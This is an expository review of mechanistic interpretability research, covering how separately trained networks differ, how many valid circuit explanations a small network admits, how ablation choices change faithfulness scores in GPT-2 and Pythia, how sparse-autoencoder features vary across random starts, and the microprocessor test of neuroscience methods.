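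| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behavior on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| Larger network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Regularization | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's random initial features. Regularization here means a penalty that pushes many weights to zero or limits the connections to a few dominant patterns.

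Making the task harder, by adding channels or lengthening the delay, made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. Huang and colleagues suggest that fewer kinds of dynamics can solve a hard task, but that the weights must move further from their random starting values and so end up further apart. To test the second part of this explanation, they varied the strength of feature learning directly. Stronger feature learning also made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike.

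Networks with similar dynamics did not always behave similarly. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike but made their errors on longer trials more varied, possibly because the networks had overfitted the training trials. Crab ganglia with similar rhythms also differed from one another in how they responded to extreme acidity.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2026 article on the study, Huang and Rajan recommend that researchers looking for a common mechanism use large networks, regularization or harder tasks. Those who want to model differences between individuals could use small networks or weak feature learning. However, if regularization makes networks agree, their agreement partly reflects the penalty and is poor evidence that animals solve the task the same way.

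The measurements also show only whether the networks in one set are more alike than those in another. They do not provide a threshold below which two networks have the same mechanism. When Huang and colleagues compared the networks' patterns of activity, ignoring how they unfold over time, the four changes did not have the same effects as they had on the dynamics.

### Evidence from larger networks

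The finding that larger networks are more alike fits the best evidence for universality. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews studies that found similar internal representations in networks with different random starts, widths and architectures. Some found them in networks trained on different sets of images, or in a network trained on images and another trained on text. The similarity increases with the networks' size and performance. Networks can also have similar circuits. Chughtai and colleagues cite Olah and colleagues, who found that many image networks develop curve detectors in their early layers, built from analogous circuits.

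But representations can be similar even when the circuits that produce and use them differ. The similarity may also come largely from the data. The review points out that, if so, researchers who study networks may ultimately be studying the structure of the data.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives an example of representations matching while weights differ. It compares language models trained from different random starts, the largest being Pythia-70m (about 70 million parameters). The models learned the same features, but the directions representing them matched only after a rotation. A feature might activate the first of two units in one model, the second in another, and both equally in a third. As with the weight symmetries, later weights can compensate for the difference. The paper predicts that, once researchers correct for the rotation, tools based on activations will transfer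 between models better than tools based on weights.

### When two networks have the same mechanism

Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how we describe them. Two of the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained have different weights and frequencies but use the same clock algorithm. A clock network and a pizza network have different output patterns but nearly the same disc in the first layer. Both also fit the more abstract algorithm of McCracken and colleagues. Marr's levels of analysis do not determine which description to use, because the clock, the pizza and the abstract algorithm all belong to his algorithmic level.

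More general descriptions cover more networks but predict less about each one. The abstract algorithm predicts roughly how many frequencies a network needs, but not which ones to remove to break a particular network, or that a pizza network will be less certain about numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Planning an ablation requires the list of frequencies, but knowing that a network uses angles may be enough to tell whether it has merely memorized its training examples.

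A general description must also exclude some networks that add correctly. If it fit all of them, universality would be true by definition. McCracken and colleagues' algorithm meets this requirement because it would not fit a network that had memorized every sum.

The appropriate level also determines what researchers can carry over from one network to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, finds that features and circuits recurring across models support weak universality. It warns that if only the weak version holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not apply to others. In the modular addition networks, the finding that one network uses angles would often apply to another, but researchers would usually have to find the frequencies again for each network.

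## Counting every valid explanation of a small network

Networks trained separately on the same task can learn different mechanisms, but even a single trained network may have more than one valid explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation of certain kinds. The networks had two inputs, each 0 or 1, and learned logical functions such as AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

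### Two ways to find an explanation

Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as an algorithm, here a series of logical steps, together with the parts of the network that carry out each step. They divide mechanistic interpretability methods into two strategies.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Researchers look for a part of the network that gives the same outputs as the whole when they run it alone. The circuit error measures how often it fails to:

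circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the whole network agree)

They then interpret each neuron in the circuit as a logical step. For example, a neuron that is active only when both inputs are 1 might represent AND. The interpretation is consistent if each neuron's activation is always above some cutoff when its step should give 1 and below it when its step should give 0, or the reverse.

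The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then locate it in the network. Finding neurons whose activations match the algorithm's steps isn't enough, because a neuron can carry a value that the network never uses, so researchers perform interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations of the neurons that supposedly represent a step. Then they run it on another input, the base, but replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones. They make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree.

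Causal abstraction holds that an algorithm describes a network if interventions on matching parts of the two have matching effects. To test this, interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) measures the share of base and source pairs for which the algorithm and the network agree after the intervention. Two binary inputs have four possible combinations, so each step has 16 pairs to test.

### Two formulas in one network

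The exclusive or (XOR) of A and B is 1 if A or B is 1, but not both. There are several ways to compute it, including these two:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

It may seem that a network has to use one formula or the other, but a made-up network with five hidden neurons passes the interchange test for both. Its first hidden layer has three neurons:

*p* = ReLU(A − B), *q* = ReLU(B − A), *r* = ReLU(A + B − 1)

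Its second hidden layer has two:

*s* = ReLU(*p* + *q* + *r*), *t* = ReLU(*r*)

The output is *s* − *t*, which counts as 1 if it is above 0.5 and as 0 otherwise.

| A | B | *p* | *q* | *r* | *s* | *t* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second layer, *s* matches A OR B and *t* matches A AND B, which are the steps of the first formula. In the first layer, *p* and *q* match the steps of the second formula.

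One test of the first formula uses the base input A = 1, B = 1 and the source input A = 1, B = 0. In the base, OR and AND are both 1, so the formula gives 0. In the source, AND is 0. Putting that value into the base gives 1 AND NOT 0, which is 1. In the network, replacing *t* = 1 with 0 changes the output from 1 − 1 = 0 to 1 − 0 = 1, so the network and the formula agree.

We can test the second formula on the same inputs by replacing the base value of A AND NOT B, which is 0, with the source value, which is 1. The formula then gives 1 OR 0, which is 1. In the network, *p* becomes 1, so *s* becomes 2 while *t* stays at 1, and the output is again 1. The network also matches both formulas on every other swap, so each step of each formula has an IIA of 1.

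The test can still reject a wrong location. The neuron *r* has the same value as *t* on every input, but the test rejects it as the location of A AND B. Replacing *r* changes *s* and *t* by the same amount, so the output stays the same when it should change according to the formula.

### How many explanations passed

Méloux and colleagues began with a trained XOR network that had two hidden layers of three neurons. They tried only two formulas. Both passed, with 159 ways in total to match their steps to neurons with a perfect IIA. Starting from circuits instead, they found 85 with a circuit error of zero. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, or about 536 each on average.

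They then trained many more networks and varied the conditions:

| Change | Explanations found by starting with circuits | Explanations found by starting with algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Widening each hidden layer from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| Training on up to four logical functions at once | Fell | Fell |
| Adding noise to the training inputs | Mean rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change (about 10) |
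| Showing some inputs more often than others | Rose | No significant change |

The medians exclude networks for which the search found no valid explanation. In the experiments that varied network size, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search in these experiments covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, and it assigned each logical step to a single neuron.

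Networks that learn several functions have less spare capacity, which may be why they had fewer explanations. Beyond four functions, the number of explanations stopped falling significantly. Noise nearly halved the number of perfect circuits, from 52 to 29 on average, but each remaining circuit had about seven times as many interpretations.

Incomplete training doesn't seem to be the main cause of the excess. Training to a much lower error only slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a logical function also had several explanations.

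Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not check all of its circuits, but they found 3,209 perfect ones in its last few layers. Any of these can be combined with the complete earlier layers, so the full network has at least 3,209 perfect circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports finding alternative circuits in larger models more often for uncertain answers than for confident ones.

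### Whether the explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they use different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons, so not all of the 45,543 interpreted circuits are rival theories. Many of the examples they published from another XOR network are closely related.

For that network they tested 56 formulas, of which only four passed. Two of the four are

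NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

The second formula is the first rewritten by a standard rule of logic, and both use the same neurons. The other two add a redundant step. All four assign A AND B, or its opposite, to the same neuron, and A OR B, or its opposite, to one or both of two other neurons. None uses A AND NOT B. So the test rejected most of the candidates, and the four that passed are much the same explanation of this network.

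Starting with circuits was far less selective, giving 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations for the same network. Some of these interpretations differ only in the cutoff that separates 0 from 1. One neuron counts as NOT (A AND B) with a cutoff of −0.003 and as NOT (A OR B) with a cutoff of 0.321. This can happen if the neuron's activation has three levels, depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are on. The cutoff can then go in either gap, and both readings are correct.

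Other interpretations do conflict. Two of them compute the output from a pair of neurons, *X* and *Y*, one as NOT *X* and the other as *Y* AND NOT *X*. These differ only when *X* and *Y* are both 0, which never happens on the four normal inputs, but an interchange intervention can make it happen. When A and B are both 1, *X* is 1 and *Y* is 0. When only A is 1, *X* is 0. Copying that 0 into the first case makes both neurons 0, and the two interpretations then predict different outputs, so at least one must be wrong. The search that starts with circuits keeps both because its consistency check doesn't include such swaps.

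The two formulas in the made-up network look compatible because they describe different layers, but combining them gives an account that fails a swap neither formula's test included. In the combined account, *s* is *p* OR *q* OR *r*, *t* equals *r*, and the output is *s* AND NOT *t*. When A is 1 and B is 0, *r* is 0. If a researcher changes *r* to 1, the combined account predicts an output of 0. In the network, *s* becomes 2 and *t* becomes 1, so the output is 1. The predictions differ because the network adds *p*, *q* and *r* where the account uses OR. An account in which *s* counts how many of them are on would pass.

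### Stricter criteria

Preferring the smallest circuit can reduce the number of explanations, but it can also leave out a neuron that the full network depends on. In the made-up network, the smallest circuit is *p*, *q* and *s*, which still compute XOR after *r* and *t* are removed. No neuron in this circuit represents A AND B, so only the second formula fits. But removing *t* alone from the full network changes its output from XOR to OR.

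Another criterion, completeness, is meant to catch such omissions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls a circuit complete if it and the full network still behave alike under ablations. The three-neuron circuit fails because it has no *t* to ablate.

Requiring the smallest circuit can also leave more than one explanation. Suppose two neurons both copy the input, and the output is on if either neuron is on. Each neuron alone is a circuit that reproduces the output perfectly, and no smaller circuit does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyzes a case with two such interchangeable explanations and points out that no preference for simplicity can distinguish them. Ablating the neurons separately and then together helps, because it shows that the output survives the loss of either one but not both. An adequate explanation therefore has to include both. *Causality is Key for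 Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the related point that changing a behavior by intervening on some components does not show that they are necessary or that no others could do the same.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal." If two neurons cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output, but removing both does not. A search that removes one neuron at a time would keep both, while a search for the smallest circuit would drop them.

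A more demanding test intervenes on several steps at once and on the parts the explanation leaves out. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 30 ways to score explanations, using ten systems with known explanations, from gases to logic circuits. It also included six wrong explanations that were hard to detect. IIA detected only two. The paper's new measure, causal abstraction error, detected all six, but it missed two without interventions on the omitted parts. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, although mistakes that affect only rare inputs take more to detect.

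This test would reject both XOR formulas as explanations of the made-up network because each leaves out neurons that can change the output when disturbed. The first formula leaves out *p*, *q* and *r*, and the second leaves out *s* and *t*. The researchers warn that an algorithm could still pass the test if it were matched to the system in a sufficiently contrived way.

Testing an explanation on new inputs helps only if they differ from the old ones in a way that could show the explanation is wrong. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examined 50 small networks that judged whether digits in colored images were large (5 or more). The intended explanation was that they used the digits' shapes. Accuracy on new images of the same kind could not show whether they did. When the researchers changed up to two variables at a time, for example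 by recoloring a digit, the intended explanation gave the wrong prediction for 52% of these interventions.

An explanation that fails on some inputs may still be right about others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate the inputs on which an explanation holds from those on which it fails, instead of reporting one overall IIA. They then look for what distinguishes the two groups. By repeating this procedure on a small logic task, they recovered an algorithm without proposing one in advance.

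### Alignment maps that fit too much

The XOR tests matched logical steps to particular neurons. In larger networks, a value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often use an alignment map, a function that converts a layer's activations into new variables. They swap the value of one new variable between inputs and convert the result back into activations. A computer searches for the map that gives the highest IIA.

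If the map can be any reversible function, the test becomes meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, for any algorithm and any network that perform the same task, some map matches one to the other. One condition is that the activations preserve all the information about the input. A flexible enough map can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate step itself, and select activations that lead to the required output. Because the map can do this computation, a match doesn't show that the network implements the algorithm.

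Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. The task was to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In one experiment, the researchers could detect the problem by testing on sentences with names they had not used to fit the map, where the IIA was low.

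Restricting the map to linear functions, such as rotations, also helped. On the same task, linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only in a fully trained model. But this restriction assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes do not.

Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a carry step in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. They used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. 27 + 64 = 91 requires carrying a 1, but 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model represents the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a variable that often had this effect.

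However, the variable combined two apparently unrelated directions in the model's activations. One separates sums that need a carry from sums that do not, and the other raises or lowers the answer by 10. The map linked them, so swapping the first also moved the activations along the second. The researchers used the same method to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, though English has no such rule.

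To check whether the model uses the supposed carry variable when it adds, the researchers removed both directions. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% when they removed random pairs of directions. They consider this strong evidence that addition does not depend on the variable, but not proof, since language models can sometimes compensate for removed parts.

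## Circuits in language models: redundancy, backup parts and dependence on method

Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate circuit and found that a small logic network can have dozens that reproduce its outputs perfectly. A language model has far too many parts for an exhaustive check, so researchers search for one good circuit and test it by ablation. A different search or test might have led them to a different circuit.

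### Attention heads and activation patching

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Most language models are transformers, which store a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Every layer adds its output to these vectors. A layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary units that works on each token separately.

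Activation patching shows which of these parts carry a given piece of information. It makes the same kind of swap as the interchange interventions in the previous section, usually between two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name. If copying one part's activations from the first prompt to the second changes the answer, that part carries information about the name, and the model uses that information.

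Researchers can replace a part's output with zero (zero ablation), its average over many prompts (mean ablation), or its output on a different prompt (resample ablation).

### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

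The researchers worked backward from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the difference between the two logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, three of which carry out the main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass on the position of the first "John". S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information to steer later heads away from both occurrences. Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. Another group, the negative name movers, lowers the logit of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

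To measure the circuit's faithfulness, they ran it with every head outside it replaced by its mean:

faithfulness = circuit's logit difference / whole model's logit difference = 3.10 / 3.56 = 87%

The explanation that the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name also predicted that repeating "Mary" as well would cause mistakes. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

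Their account covers only the attention heads, and they left the MLPs intact throughout. A preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium suggested more complicated behavior, because some heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name.

### Parts that take over when others are gone

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to do their job. They identified the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, only four of these closely resembled the name movers. Two others attended to both names equally, and the remaining two mostly attended to or copied the subject. The backups are therefore more like different parts that can do the same job than identical spares.

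To test whether their circuit was complete, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared the resulting logit differences. These were similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the sets with the largest mismatch, the gap reached 3.09, almost the size of the original effect.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer's attention heads or MLP at a time.

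They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much the logit falls after the layer is ablated, once later layers have responded. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which is surprising because an ablation can also disrupt the layers that follow. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of what the ablation removed from the logit.

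Ablation can misrank layers when later layers compensate for a missing one. Suppose layer P adds 2 to the answer's logit, and later layers restore 1.4 when P is removed. Ablating P lowers the logit by only 0.6. Layer Q adds 0.8 and nothing replaces it, so ablating Q lowers the logit by the full 0.8. Ranking the layers by ablation effect therefore puts Q first, although P contributes more when the model runs normally. The ablation correctly measures the net effect of removing P, but not P's direct contribution to the logit.

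Ablating several parts together can reveal the compensation, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

Some apparent compensation may not involve a backup. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the vectors. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions was about −0.2, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The larger the first layer's contribution, the more the next layer reverses. If an ablation removes the first layer, the next one should have less to reverse, so the net loss should be smaller than the first layer's contribution even though nothing has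 replaced it. This can't explain the backup name movers found in GPT-2, because that model doesn't show the pattern.

### How faithfulness depends on the ablation

The name circuit's score of 87% depended on how Wang and colleagues tested it. They ablated whole heads, replaced their outputs with mean values, and treated a head as part of the circuit only at particular positions in the sentence. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other choices. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Resample ablation generally gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating the heads outside the circuit at every position also generally lowered the scores.

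Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. The test that best matches this description gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the whole model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that make the right answer less likely. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), scores for circuits in two other models ranged from 7% to 348%.

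The way researchers average the scores also matters. Suppose the whole model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues averaged the scores of individual prompts, which varied widely, and got much higher results. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on many of the prompts.

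These tests can disagree about which connections belong in a circuit even when the algorithm is known, so there may be no single right test. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One program computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. In its transformer, one connection matters only because it carries each character's position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation substitutes the connection's value from another prompt, where the positions are the same, so the connection seems unnecessary.

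Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on these transformers. All three used resample ablation or an approximation of it, but the reference circuits assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the reference circuits for resample ablation and had all three methods ablate connections, each method recovered the circuits perfectly. Dhawan's results on the fly vision model similarly depended on the choice of ablation.

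The ablation therefore helps to define what the circuit explains. Mean ablation in GPT-2 small preserves whatever is common to all the sentences, including the information that the next word should be a name. The 26 heads explain how the model selects between Mary and John, but not how it predicts that a name comes next.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, held the task and the ablation fixed and changed only the words in the prompts. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt was a list of unrelated words that ended by repeating its first five, and the model had to give the word that had followed those five the first time. With three repeated words instead of five, the prompt "A B C D … A B C" requires the answer D, however common the words are. The researchers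 made four sets of prompts from words in different frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and a fifth set from a mixture.

The researchers found the circuits with ACDC, an automatic search that ablates connections one at a time and discards those whose ablation changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold. They ran it three times, with fresh prompts, for each of the five sets of words in each of the five models, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, the circuits kept about 2.8% of the 80,581 connections. In all but the smallest model, every circuit reached at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Ablating any of the 75 circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

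The circuits differed considerably. The researchers measured overlap as

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

| Model | Overlap, same word band | Overlap, different bands | Share of benefit that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
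| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Word frequency had a small but statistically reliable effect on which connections the search kept. But most of the variation was unrelated to frequency, since repeated searches within one frequency band also produced quite different circuits.

Redundancy can produce this variation. Suppose a model has two routes for a signal, A and B, and either is enough. If the search tests A first, ablating it changes little because B still works, so the search discards A. It then keeps B, because removing both would block the signal. If it tested B first, it would keep A instead. In a search over thousands of connections, slight differences between prompts can determine which route is kept in many such cases.

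The last column of the table shows whether the differences between bands matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that the search had kept for all five sets of words, then added those it had kept for only one set. If the added connections were specialized for rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4b, they raised accuracy by an average of 75.6 percentage points on the words they came from and 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred.

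The researchers inferred a shared mechanism from two further results. First, when they copied activations from the end of one prompt into a prompt from another band, the four larger models gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. Second, the core contains a copying mechanism known from earlier research. Previous-token heads mark each word with the word before it, and induction heads use these marks to find where the current word appeared earlier and copy the word that came next. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern were in the core.

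To check that these tests don't find a shared mechanism everywhere, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. In six of them, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different parts. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks built to have them.

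In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits kept more connections. The connections found for one frequency band also helped that band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but that method left the three largest models barely able to do the task, so there was little to compare. The search kept or dropped each connection for the whole prompt, so it could have missed differences between positions. A smaller test on matching verbs to their subjects gave similar results, with 94 to 99% of the benefit transferring between bands.

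How complete a circuit looks also depends on whether researchers test its connections or its parts. The search may keep only a few of a head's many connections to later parts, but many studies leave all of them working when they test the circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, the core was about 12% accurate when only its own connections worked. When all of its parts' outgoing connections worked, it was about 97% accurate and would have looked like a nearly complete explanation.

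Ablating one circuit stops the copying, so the model probably doesn't contain several complete, separate copying circuits. The 15 circuits in each model share a common core but differ in their supporting connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues don't determine how much of this variety arises because the search is unstable and how much comes from alternative routes in the model.

### Feature dictionaries from different random starts

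Heads and single units are often poor building blocks for an explanation because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) discuss this problem, known as polysemanticity, in *Unboxing the Black Box*. Researchers often deal with it by training a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions, or features, and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of them:

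activation ≈ *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is the direction of one feature and each *c* is its coefficient. For any token, almost all coefficients are zero. Ideally, each feature has one recognizable meaning, such as "adverbs of frequency".

Dictionaries trained on the same activations learn partly different features when their random starting values differ. If the model had one true set of features, they should all find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared in dictionaries of about 33,000 features for one layer of Pythia-160m, and 30% in dictionaries of about 131,000 features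 for a layer of Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings that another dictionary lacked, so they were not all noise. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while an older type that penalizes large coefficients overlapped more than the newer type that keeps a fixed number of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

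*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that the disagreement matters less than these percentages imply. The researchers trained 96 dictionaries, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, though most features reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. Agreement was higher than in the earlier study, perhaps partly because the dictionaries were smaller.

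Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they were active. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space in every dictionary, although their individual directions differed. In the same way, two people could describe all the same places on a flat map, one using north and east and the other using northeast and northwest. Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the disagreement between dictionaries is of this kind. If so, an explanation that refers to the region might hold for every dictionary, unlike one that names a single unstable feature.

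### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs connect features into circuits. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a replacement model, in which learned features stand in for a language model's MLPs. They drew a separate graph for each prompt, showing the active features and how strongly each one contributed to the others and to the answer. The features only approximate the MLPs' outputs, so the graph also includes error terms for the unexplained difference. The replacement model takes its attention patterns from the original model, so the graph can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to one word rather than another.

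A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model much larger than GPT-2. The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

Similar graphs can also mispredict the effects of interventions. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied dictionaries for neighboring layers of small Pythia models, without Anthropic's replacement model. These dictionaries score every feature and keep only those with the highest scores. Suppose a dictionary keeps two features and the top three scores are 5, 4 and 3.9. If an intervention lowers the second score to 3.8, the third feature replaces the second, and its coefficient jumps from 0 to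 3.9. A standard graph misses the third feature because it includes only features that were active before the intervention.

Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. For one pair of layers, the standard graph's typical error was 74% of the size of the true change in the coefficients. Li reduced the error to 12% by predicting all the scores and then selecting the top features again. In a different type of dictionary, which keeps every feature with a positive score, the standard graph's error was only 7.5%.

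However, Li's correction made predictions of the model's behavior worse. On a test of subject-verb agreement, the average error in the predicted change in the logit difference was 0.285 with the corrected graph and 0.146 with the standard one. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237. When one feature replaces another, the dictionary's version of the activations changes abruptly, but the model's own activations may hardly change, because the part that the dictionary misses offsets the jump. Li's test held that part fixed, so the corrected graph could describe the features accurately and still predict the model's behavior poorly.

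### Training models to have few connections

Another approach is to train a model to have simple circuits. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with most weights forced to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then took simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the matching quotation mark, and removed every part of the model that each task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar overall performance, and people could often follow them connection by connection.

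Sparse networks may also have fewer alternative explanations. When Lappalainen and colleagues retrained copies of digit-classifying networks, the copies resembled the originals much more closely if connections were sparse. But those copies started from the correct connections, which a circuit search has to find.

For a given size, models with fewer connections are less capable, and the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. An ordinary model trained on the same text may also do a task differently from a sparse one, so researchers would have to test whether a circuit found in the sparse model explains the ordinary model too.

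## Does an explanation have to be unique? The microprocessor test and the competing positions

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation of a language model's behavior, so they cannot check directly whether their methods find it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 computer chip. This 1975 chip, or a nearly identical version, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari video game console.

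### A chip with every connection known

An earlier project had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Transistors are electrical switches that all work in the same predictable way, so this map was enough to simulate the chip running real games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviors. They recorded the state of every transistor while each game started up.

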